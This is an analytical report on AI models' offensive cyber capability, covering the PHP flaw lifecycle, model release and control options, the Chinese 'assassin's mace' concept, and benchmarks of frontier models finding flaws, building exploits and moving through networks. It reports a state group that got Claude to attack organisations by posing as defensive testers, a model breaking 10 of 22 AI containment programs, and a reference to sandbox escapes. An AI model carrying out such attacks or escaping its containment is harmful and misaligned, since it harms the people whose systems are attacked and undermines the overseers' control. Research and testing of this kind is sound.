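# AI hacking capability as a state's "assassin's mace", and the case for and against keeping it closed

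## Software flaws, AI models and the ways of releasing them

AI hacking capability is an AI model's ability to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them against the software's users. Spies and criminals have long collected such flaws by hand and kept the best ones secret. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that by October 2025 AI systems could find, prove and repair flaws in real software without human help. Governments can now also keep secret the models that find the flaws. The value of that secrecy depends on how flaws come to light and get repaired, and on who controls a model once it exists.

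### One flaw, from the code to the patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. One vulnerability, listed as CVE-2026-109618 in the public register, caused worldwide alarm in October 2026. It was in PHP, a programming language that more than 70 per cent of websites use, by some estimates. PHP limits the memory that a web request may use. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a request that hit this limit at exactly the wrong moment could leave behind half-built internal data, which PHP later treated as valid. This corrupted memory, and an attacker who could control the corruption could run commands on the server without a password.

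The flaw had lurked in the code for more than a decade, as Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts, before an outside audit turned it up in 2024. Until then it was a zero-day: a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of, so that no fix exists. (Many practitioners use the word more loosely, for any flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is out.)

The audit did not lead to a repair. PHP's developers knew of the defect but did not know how to take over a server with it, and each fix they considered risked breaking older programs or forcing changes on other people's extensions. By the foundation's account in Greig (2026), *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. Without an exploit (working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control), a dangerous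 flaw is hard to tell from a harmless bug, and a few engineers must weigh it against all their other work.

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported this flaw and a related one. Calif had working exploits, which Whittaker credits to a new group of researchers and some help from AI. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. The foundation then made the fix its top priority.

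Calif followed the usual practice, coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and allows a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before the details become public. PHP's developers took 71 days to produce a fix, which is quick for the industry. Lbath and colleagues studied a sample of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to software makers, and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016.

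The secret leaked before the period ended. Rumours spread on social media, Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake, and a software distributor with an advance copy of the fix shipped it early. A patch gives clues to the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that Amazon had already recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patch. The corrected versions of PHP came out on 21 October.

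An exploit only gives access. In the intrusion that follows, the attacker runs commands, collects passwords, moves to other computers on the network and copies or destroys data. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) describes how a researcher watched attackers take control of decoy servers, called honeypots, in the days after the patch. It also reports that Unit 42, the research division of security company Palo Alto Networks, linked a break-in at a European government agency to the PHP flaws, then withdrew the finding because it could not confirm how the attacker had got in. The difficulty of tracing a real intrusion to a particular flaw helps anyone who wants to use a secret flaw more than once.

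Attackers can exploit a flaw for a long time before it becomes public. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, cite an older study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average, and the longest had lasted 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. The sample is small and leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, but the findings are plausible. A flaw can stay secret while a few attackers use it carefully, and disclosure then reveals it to everyone else while many machines still lack the fix.

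### Why machines stay exposed after the patch

A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. On the day of the PHP release, operators were still working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell whether it had arrived. An analysis that Greig cites counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them ran versions that the project no longer updates, and only 85,000 had been on the latest release before the emergency. These figures count addresses running PHP, not confirmed vulnerable machines. Cisco's threat researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. PHP is also built into other companies' products. Cisco and Oracle both had to publish lists of affected equipment, and customers who own such devices have to wait for the manufacturer to supply a fix.

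PHP is not the only server software that often runs in outdated versions. Arakas et al. examined six common server programs, including PHP, on some 44 million internet-facing servers and found at least 6 million machines running a version that no longer gets security updates. Even when a patch exists, installing it can take a long time. *SoK* cites a study of enterprises in which a patch could take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of machines, and a Verizon finding that in 2025 organisations had fully repaired only 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using. The causes listed in *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) include limited resources, the risk that an update breaks a working system, and poor records of what an organisation runs. Small firms without a security budget tend to patch last.

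Slow patching does not always end in disaster. Nine days after the PHP release, Whittaker judged that mass hacks had largely failed to materialise. But an attacker may want to breach just one particular ministry or power company, and outsiders can seldom check whether or when that target installed the fix.

### Models, weights and who controls them

A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's performance, and the model uses them to calculate an output from an input. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model takes many specialised chips. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. For hacking,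 people usually turn a model into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it read code, run commands and try again after a failure.

Developers can share a model to different degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scale. Four positions are enough to discuss hacking.

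| Release option | Who can use the model | Who can monitor use | Who can refuse or withdraw use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept inside the developer or the state | The holder's own staff and agents | The holder alone | The holder |
| Offered to selected users | Vetted companies, agencies or researchers | The developer, through its service | The developer, user by user |
| Offered to the public with safeguards | Anyone who signs up | The developer, across a great many accounts | The developer, by filter, account ban or shutdown |
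| Published as weights | Anyone with the file and enough hardware | Nobody, beyond a user's own systems | Nobody, once copies are out |

In the first three rows the model is closed, and its weights stay where they are. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer who serves a closed model can update its filters, watch for suspicious use, cut off a customer or shut the model down. These controls do not all work equally well. In 2025 a group that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, attributed to the Chinese state got Claude to attack about thirty organisations by telling it that the work was defensive security testing. The model's refusals failed to prevent this, and Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign only after a small number of the intrusions had succeeded.

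Withdrawing access to a model also works, but it can cut off more users than intended. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

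Such an order could not have reached a model whose weights were already public. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machines and needs no connection to the developer. Users can copy it, pass it on and retrain it until it no longer refuses anything. It also comes without the filters and account checks of a hosted service. The developer may publish a safer version later, but the old copies keep working. A company that rents out access to an open-weight model can still police its own customers, but they can switch to another company or run the model themselves. Theft of closed weights is so serious for the same reason, since the thief gets everything that a public release would have provided.

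A model can be closed without being secret, and the difference matters greatly for a weapon. A state could forbid a company to publish a model's weights but still let it sell access to millions of people, and every rival could then test the model and prepare for it. Only a model that stays inside the developer or the state, or goes to a few users sworn to secrecy, can surprise a rival.

### A flaw, a stock and a model

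A state that wants to keep a hacking capability secret may be hiding any of three things, and it can lose each in a different way.

A single flaw is the most fragile, because it loses most of its value once the maker learns of it and the intended target installs the patch. The state that holds the flaw cannot control when that happens. Somebody else may find the flaw, or a programmer may rewrite the faulty code for unrelated reasons. Using the flaw is also risky, because a victim who notices the intrusion may recover the exploit.

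A stock of exploits spreads that risk over many programs. How fast the stock decays depends on how often other people find the same flaws. *SoK* cites a 2017 estimate from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, of about 5.7 per cent a year. At that rate, if every rediscovery leads to a patch, about 75 of 100 secret flaws would be left after five years. At 30 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, 17 would be left. Nobody has published a rate for 2026, but there is reason to think it has gone up. Several parties found the PHP flaws within weeks of each other. Researchers are also reporting more old flaws in widely used programs, the kind a long-term collector would have saved. Among flaws in code of known age, they reported severe ones at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025.

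Losing any one flaw matters much less to a state with an AI model, because the model can look for another. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners, found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and independent firms confirmed 90.6 per cent of the 1,752 findings that they assessed. Searching with a model also builds up a stock of unfixed flaws. By November 2026 the makers of the affected software had fixed about a quarter of the 1,871 Anthropic reports that an outside firm had reviewed first, and 5 per cent of the 3,216 that Anthropic had sent them directly. Anthropic reported those flaws to get them fixed, but a state with the same model could keep them secret.

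The public can know that a model exists while its weights stay private, as with Mythos Preview, so the holder does not need complete secrecy. Opponents cannot eliminate the model with a patch, but they can use their own models to fix flaws in their software before an attack. The holder loses its advantage if someone steals the model or another developer trains one about as good. The latter can happen without spying or any mistake by the holder.

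In 2026 developers and governments began to withhold models because of their hacking capability. Some analysts expect a state, above all China, to go further and treat such a model as an "assassin's mace", a Chinese expression for a hidden weapon that beats a stronger opponent. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have kept following the closed ones. They were about eight months behind on the twelve security benchmarks that Lbath and colleagues compared, and other evaluators put the gap at four to seven months. This raises the question of whether withholding a model protects anyone or only delays the day when everyone has an equally capable one, and who would gain from such a delay.

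## What "assassin's mace" means in Chinese strategy

*Shashoujian*, the Chinese word translated as "assassin's mace", consists of three characters that mean kill, hand and mace. *Demystifying Shashoujian* (Bruzdzinski, 2004) describes the mace, a real weapon, as a club similar to a crowbar, 15 to 20 inches long and weighing a few pounds, which a fighter could hide in a wide sleeve. It could break a sword, or crush a skull through a helmet, before the victim knew the attacker was armed. Using it well took long practice and a talent for deception.

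Bruzdzinski also retells a legend about the word from a Taiwanese source. General Xin Xiong, who lived under the Tang dynasty (618–907), had inherited a rare skill with the mace. He taught his cousin Lou Cheng the most effective strokes except the best one, the shashoujian, because Lou might become the better fighter if he knew it. In this story the word means a technique rather than the mace itself, which Lou also had. Xin's advantage lasted only as long as nobody else learned the stroke.

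Bruzdzinski calls the word's real origin elusive, and one legend from one source is not enough to establish it. The legend is more useful for showing what the word suggests to people who know it.

### A definition wide enough for almost anything

The fullest military definition that Bruzdzinski found comes from Senior Colonel Yang Zhibo, a researcher at the Chinese air force's command college, who wrote in the air force newspaper in 2002. For Yang, shashoujian was whatever the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, needed to win a future local war against a high-technology enemy. It included both equipment and combat methods, such as ways of dealing with stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and early-warning radar planes. Yang had in mind a system that all the services would use on land, at sea and in the air, and he thought one or two advanced weapons would not be enough.

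Yang wanted China to develop this system itself. First, weapons and tactics that a country can buy abroad are common knowledge, so the enemy knows them too. This is General Xin's point that a stroke no longer gives an advantage once others have learned it. Second, foreign governments may refuse to sell the ones that are still secret. Third, a supplier can stop deliveries during a war. Yang thought China could use foreign technology in the system but should not import a complete one.

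Few writers kept to Yang's conditions. *China's Military Strategy Toward the U.S.* (Pillsbury, 2001) collects Chinese uses of the word from 1995 to 2001, which cover nuclear weapons, lasers, cruise missiles, electromagnetic pulse bombs that disable electronics, and systems for protecting information. One author listed five air defence missiles, including a shoulder-fired one and two versions of the Russian S-300. China had imported the S-300, and its makers advertised it. Chinese authors also gave the name to other countries' forces, including a Russian mobile nuclear missile and two American airborne divisions.

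Attacks on computers appear early in Pillsbury's collection. In 1996 General Pan Junfeng, who directed foreign military studies at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, wrote that China could disable American command centres by changing their data, mislead headquarters with false information and gain control of the banking system. He recommended that China create shashoujian weapons. A year later Admiral Yang Yushu proposed an information warfare system that included them, and in 2001 an author in a state news magazine called for research on such weapons to attack an enemy's network. Chinese officers had thus been discussing this category for thirty years when the newsletter ChinaTalk applied the term to an AI model.

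A shashoujian does not have to be secret. Bruzdzinski quotes Chinese authors who use the word for nuclear missile submarines, whose existence China wants its enemies to know about. By his account, PLA writers wanted to conceal some shashoujian weapons for surprise and reveal others as a deterrent. The English word "assassin" makes concealment sound essential, but much of the Chinese usage does not require it.

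### From Jiang Zemin to Xi Jinping

The word rose to prominence under Jiang Zemin, who commanded the PLA from 1989 to 2005. In early 1991 the United States and its allies defeated Iraq in a few weeks with stealth aircraft and guided weapons that China could not match. That June, according to the South China Morning Post's *When China's military lagged behind US, it pursued an 'assassin's mace' tactic*, Jiang told a seminar that China had to develop its own assassin's mace weapons to stand any chance against a powerful opponent. This date is surprisingly early, because Pillsbury's chronology begins in 1995 and he found no senior leader who endorsed the idea before the late 1990s. Either he missed the seminar or its proceedings did not appear in the publications he searched.

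Jiang's statements from 1999 and 2000 are better documented. In May 1999, after NATO aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, he told military leaders that China must master a new shashoujian as quickly as possible to protect its sovereignty and security. He repeated the demand in August, in remarks that became public only in February 2001, when a Communist Party official quoted them in the PLA's newspaper. A Hong Kong paper reported in August 2000 that Jiang had turned down the military's request for a large budget increase and ordered the development of shashoujian instead. Another leak that November connected the order with Taiwan and possible American intervention there. The two leaks are weaker evidence than the published quotation, but they offer a believable motive, which is that China could not afford to match the American armed forces and wanted a few weapons that would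 make matching them unnecessary.

English translations of these statements can mislead. The US government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service, on which most American analysts depended, had translated the word in at least 15 different ways since 1996. Bruzdzinski's list includes "trump card weapons", "silver bullets", "magic weapon" and "vital acupuncture point weapons". Readers could easily have missed that the same Chinese word kept recurring. Mark Gabrielson notes in *Shashoujian* (China-US Focus, 2013) that one English version of Jiang's August 1999 speech used "military transformation" where others referred to the mace. But always using "assassin's mace" makes even a casual remark sound like a threat.

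Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao, rarely mentioned the idea. Xi Jinping told a conference on military equipment in 2014 that the PLA needed to develop assassin's maces. The South China Morning Post found no later occasion when he said this about the armed forces, but he kept using the term for civilian matters such as high-speed trains, electric cars and independence from foreign suppliers.

The use most relevant to AI belongs to this civilian group. In *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, on 19 April 2016, Xi (2016) told officials, experts and the heads of internet companies that China's dependence on other countries for core technology was its greatest hidden danger. He then divided core technology into three kinds: basic technology in common use, "asymmetric technology, or 'trump card' technology", and advanced or disruptive technology. The Chinese term translated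 here as "trump card" is *shashoujian*, so another translator could have written "assassin's mace technology".

"Trump card" suits the speech better. Xi's examples were chips and operating systems. Like Yang, he said that China could not buy core technology and had to develop the most crucial parts itself. But he also wanted research to lead to products that people would use, and complained that it ended in reports and prototypes. This is almost the reverse of what General Xin did with his best stroke. A Chinese company could sell a trump card in Xi's sense all over the world, as long as China kept the ability to make it. Xi did not use the term in another part of the speech, where he called for stronger cyber defences and deterrence and complained that others had planes and artillery while China still had broadswords and spears.

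The civilian setting does not rule out military use. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* (2018) describes a speech two years later in which Xi called core technologies "important instruments of the state" and asked for closer integration of civilian and military work on cybersecurity and information technology. A company's product can therefore also be one the armed forces want, and the word *shashoujian* alone does not show whether a speaker has civilian or military use in mind.

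### A weapons programme or a figure of speech

American analysts have argued since about 2001 over whether the term means anything in particular. Michael Pillsbury, a consultant to the US Defense Department, thought it did, and connected it with a doctrine that Chinese officers call "the inferior defeats the superior". In this doctrine, the weaker side studies its opponent to find his "acupuncture points", the few places where a blow would disable the whole body. It makes him complacent, then strikes those points at the right moment with a weapon he does not expect, and the shock paralyses him. On this view, whether a weapon qualifies depends on its effect on one particular opponent, so being a good weapon is not enough.

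Pillsbury's main evidence was the rising rank of the people who used the term. In 1995 they were researchers at a naval institute. By 1997 they included the commander of the navy and the commanders of two military regions, and by 1999 the chief of the general staff and Jiang. Pillsbury also gathered from interviews with Chinese officers that the PLA taught parts of the doctrine in classified courses. One senior strategist told him the term was not open for discussion.

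Bruzdzinski went further and described a secret "998 State Security Project" to develop these weapons, which Communist Party leaders had supposedly approved in August 1999. He relied largely on Hong Kong newspapers. He also cited the party official's February 2001 article as confirmation, but the passage he quotes only repeats Jiang's call for new shashoujian and does not name a project. Bruzdzinski acknowledged that the Chinese discussions "by no means indicate or prove" that a secret programme exists, but added that nobody could prove that it did not.

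Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, answered in 2002 by counting how often the word appeared and where. According to Gabrielson's summary in China-US Focus, Johnston hardly found it in Chinese military and political writing before 1999, but economics writers had been using it widely for some time. It was also common in popular culture, where sports commentators used it for a team's best goalscorer and advice columns for a winning smile. Johnston suggested "silver bullet" as a translation. The journalist Soyoung Ho made fun of the other view in *Panda Slugger*, a profile of Pillsbury in Washington Monthly. She compared it to a Chinese researcher hearing an American official ask for "kick-ass weapons" and concluding that the United States had a secret kick-ass weapons programme. Pillsbury replied in a letter, *China hawk talk*, that Ho had severely misunderstood the debate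 over China policy.

Johnston and Ho have the better case on what the word means, and some of their best evidence is in Pillsbury's own list. Chinese officers apply the term to American paratroopers and to shoulder-fired missiles, so it is unlikely to be the name of a secret class of Chinese weapons. The Pentagon seems to have lost interest in the term. Its annual report on Chinese military power used "assassin's mace" in every edition from 2003 to 2009 and dropped it in 2010.

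But the sceptics' point about language does not rule out that China was developing such weapons. A general who uses a cliché like "game-changers" may still get funding for the weapons he describes. By Johnston's own count, military use of the term also rose around 1999, which fits the embassy bombing and growing concern about Taiwan at the time.

If the sceptics are right, the label proves very little. A Chinese official who called an AI model a shashoujian might mean that it is a weapon China should keep to itself, or he might be praising a successful export. Analysts would have to look instead at who may use the model, whether its developer may publish the weights, and whether the armed forces are paying for it. Whatever the term means, a country that expects to face a stronger opponent still has reason to look for a cheap and unexpected way to disable it.

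China's need for such weapons may be shrinking. Song Zhongping, a former PLA instructor, told the South China Morning Post that the country had relied on assassin's maces when its equipment was immature and now concentrates on building up its forces as a whole. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought that sea mines and anti-carrier missiles were still very important in Chinese planning for a conflict with the United States. These views are compatible, because a military that no longer depends on a few special weapons can still keep them and plan to use them.

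### Five tests, tried on a missile and a mine

Chinese accounts of what a shashoujian should do yield five tests that apply whether or not anyone uses the word. The weapon must target something the stronger side depends on, as the talk of acupuncture points implies. It must cost far less than what it defeats, since Jiang offered it in place of a bigger budget. It must take the opponent by surprise. Its effect must be decisive, ideally ending the fight in a single blow. Finally, the opponent must not have it, which is why Xin kept his stroke from his cousin and why Yang distrusted imports.

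The DF-21D, an anti-ship ballistic missile, is a good test case because Chinese state media have called it an assassin's mace. *Technology Determines Tactics* (Blasko, 2011) describes it as a conventional warhead that can steer towards a moving ship, mounted on an existing missile with a range of about 1,500 kilometres. Its main target is the American aircraft carrier.

The difficulty is hitting a moving ship. Pillsbury summarises a design that five Chinese engineers published in 2000, in which a satellite or drone finds the carrier and sends its position to the missile just before launch. The missile takes roughly ten minutes to arrive, and a carrier sailing at 30 knots covers about nine kilometres in that time. The warhead must therefore search for the ship with its own radar as it comes down, recognise it and resist jamming. The engineers called their scheme "simple and easily feasible".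 According to an American admiral whom Blasko quotes, by January 2011 China had fired the missile over land but, as far as the US Navy knew, never over water at a manoeuvring target.

The missile does threaten something the United States depends on. After China fired missiles near Taiwan in 1996, Washington sent two carrier groups to the area, and it would probably want to do so again in a war over the island. Blasko objects that a carrier group is an American strong point, and that PLA doctrine advises against confronting the enemy's main striking force directly. The test is ambiguous on this point, since a country may defend something well because it depends heavily on it. The ideal target is therefore something the opponent needs but has not defended well.

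A carrier costs billions of dollars and a missile a small fraction of that, but the missile is useless without satellites, radars and a command network that can pass a ship's position to dispersed launch units in time. A fair cost comparison includes all of these, along with the money spent on earlier failures. Blasko considers a much cheaper possibility, that Chinese articles about the missile might deter the US Navy to some extent even if the system did not work. The articles might also lead the Navy to spend more on defence against ballistic missiles and less on defence against the anti-ship cruise missiles that China already had.

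Such publicity gives up surprise. By 2011 American officers and scholars had been discussing the missile for years, and the navy had had time to look for countermeasures. Blasko points out that firing it at a carrier would mean fighting at a time and place the enemy expects, which goes against the PLA's own teaching.

He also doubts that the blow would be decisive. Sinking a carrier might kill thousands of people, and he asks whether Chinese leaders believe the United States would then stop fighting. If it didn't, they would have to expect retaliation from a country with much larger forces. Even a weapon that works perfectly can fail to be decisive, because the result depends on how the opponent responds.

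Exclusivity is the criterion the missile meets best. No other country had tried to build such a system, and the United States could not have threatened China with the same thing in 2011 anyway, because China had no aircraft carrier in service. Blasko concludes that the threat of the missile, real or imagined, may matter more than its use. Keeping American carriers further from the Chinese coast would be a considerable achievement, but the missile would do this as a known deterrent, unlike the hidden weapon that the term "assassin's mace" describes.

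Sea mines are older and far simpler, and they do better on some of the tests. In 1991, Iraqi mines seriously damaged two American warships, the *Tripoli* and the *Princeton*. Wong, in *Mine Warfare in the Asia-Pacific*, writes that Chinese planners noticed how much this limited and rudimentary mining effort had achieved. The subtitle of *Chinese Mine Warfare* (Erickson, Murray and Goldstein, 2009) calls China's mines an assassin's mace capability. Mines also target a weakness that the United States has neglected. Connell and Walberg (2025), in *Don't Sweep Minesweepers Under the Rug*, still found the US Navy's mine warfare dangerously weak. Mines can surprise without being secret, because a ship's captain may know that they exist but not where they are. However, they are not reliably decisive, since both ships stayed afloat and Iraq lost the war.

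Mines are not exclusive to China, since Russia and Iran also have large stocks and the United States can lay its own. Geography still makes them useful to China. In a war over Taiwan, American ships would have to enter waters near China, while Chinese ships would not need to approach California. A weapon that both sides have can therefore favour the side that depends less on what it destroys. Hacking gives neither country such a simple advantage, because American and Chinese networks run many of the same programs, and a flaw in one program can expose both countries.

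## What the most capable models can do in a cyberattack

How well an AI model could serve as a hidden weapon depends on how much of an attack it can carry out. The attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit for it, move from the first computer to the intended targets and, in most operations, stay unnoticed throughout. During 2026 the best closed models became very good at finding flaws and building exploits, and became able to move through simulated company networks. They seem to have improved least at staying unnoticed, though few public tests measure it.

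Testers usually switch off the filters that block harmful requests, because they want to measure the most a model can do. The scores therefore reflect the capability available to someone who holds the model's weights, which is more than an ordinary subscriber would get.

### Finding flaws

In the spring of 2026, a small team at Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview search widely used programs for zero-days. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a simple procedure. The model first ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Many copies of the model then each examined a different file in a closed-off environment with no internet connection. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws and wrote a report. A final copy judged whether the reported flaw was real and serious enough to matter.

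A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. The worst flaw they found was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP, the internet's standard connection protocol. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total is a fairer measure of the cost. That total also covered several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing library, cost about $10,000 and found several flaws, including one that automated testing had missed for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues thought that flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

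In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie called such examples a "highlight reel" and asked how often the model had reported flaws that did not exist. Anthropic had published only a narrower figure, that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of the 198 reports they reviewed. Independent firms later confirmed about nine in ten of the findings they checked, which answers most of this objection. Their check does not give the error rate of the raw output, since the findings had presumably passed the model's own screening first. Schneier and Lie also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a published example tells the second searcher where to look.

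Newer models have gone further. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, gave it 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planting any flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, in a browser's JavaScript engine (the component that runs the code in web pages) and in an up-to-date mobile device. The database flaw let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the seven in the top category. Irregular's predictions of difficulty were evidently rough, since Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the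 medium ones.

Much of the software that a government would want to attack has no public source code, so the attacker has to reverse-engineer it, working out what it does from the finished program. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in findings summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, reported that models were still much worse at this than at other stages of an attack. By September that weakness had largely gone, at least in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved 99.2 per cent of 262 reverse-engineering tasks when given four tries at each, against 68.7 per cent for Sol. The tasks came from only 19 programs, but these were privately written, so the model could not have seen them in training.

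Anthropic's models have also kept improving. The company found that Mythos 5.1 equalled or beat Mythos 5 across its internal hacking tests. It reported that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was better still at finding flaws, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

### Building exploits

The larger change in 2026 was in exploitation. In March Anthropic still described its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, but produced only two working exploits for them in several hundred attempts. On the same test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, which is a very large improvement even though the test was limited. All 181 successful attempts targeted that one set of flaws, which Firefox's maker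 had already fixed, and the exploits worked on the engine running by itself, without the rest of the browser.

Anthropic did not specifically train Mythos Preview to build exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general progress in programming, reasoning and working independently. Any company that improves its models' programming may therefore also make them better at hacking without intending to. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names exploit-building as a main reason Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview generally.

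The most careful public test of this skill comes from outside the AI companies. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, Edge and other browsers on billions of devices. Each model received the faulty source code, a short description and the patch that had fixed the flaw, so the test measures exploitation, not discovery. V8's normal protections stayed on. Each model had three runs at each flaw, and only the best result counted. A run could last up to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one action.

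They also graded partial progress. A model may make the engine crash, then gain limited control inside it, then get past the sandbox (a barrier meant to contain the damage), and finally run code of its own choosing. A program checks each stage against random values that change every time, so a model cannot score by merely claiming success. For four of the closed models, Lee and Brumley found the following numbers of flaws, out of 41, at each stage:

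| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the engine | Past the engine's sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |

GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best public model, exploited one flaw to run its own code when it used OpenAI's programming tool instead of the researchers' plain set-up. Mythos Preview cost $204 a run, so three runs on each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers outside researchers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws.

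Mythos Preview's runs cost four times as much as GPT-5.5's, and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* suggests that OpenAI could have closed the gap by spending more. Lee and Brumley's data suggest otherwise, because the weaker models got stuck at very different points in their runs rather than simply using up their 300 turns. Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser flaws himself, read Mythos Preview's transcripts and compared its work to that of a "fairly competent" specialist. The model reproduced one flaw that, by his account, human researchers had failed to crack for over a year.

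By July the strongest closed models were running their own code on an average of 20 of the benchmark's 41 flaws, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI allowed five attempts per flaw and warned that the score might be inflated, because the flaws were public and the model may have learned about them in training. In one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and exploited a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 severe V8 flaws that had become public only after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra ran its own code far more often than Sol on this test too, and that it also found and used two zero-days. Astra's skill therefore goes well beyond memory, but its perfect score on the first test can't be used to measure how far.

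All these tests start from a known flaw, but a state with a secret weapon would want exploits for unknown ones. OpenAI tested this by asking Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, with help from up to 64 subordinate agents. Human experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, the model had a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI published neither the cost nor a success rate.

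Based on these results, OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level of its safety framework, the first model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can develop zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. One browser and one operating system are a small sample for showing that Astra can exploit "many" systems. Another internal test adds some support. Astra broke 10 of 22 programs of the kind OpenAI uses to contain its own models, nearly all through zero-days, while Sol broke one.

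### Moving through a network

After the first break-in, an attacker must succeed at many smaller steps in sequence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure how well models do this. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Each of the leading models had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

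AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show which of the two models is better, since a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The later improvement is clearer. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times in ten. By July the best closed models were finishing six or seven times in ten and reaching step 28.5 on average.

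The NCSC put the cost of a full attempt at a simulated company attack, by a public model of early 2026, at about £65. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February the institute estimated that the length of tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat that trend. In September Irregular tested Astra on ten operations that required it to plan, adapt and recover from its own failures. Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts, compared with 27 per cent for Sol, and completed nine of the ten operations at least once.

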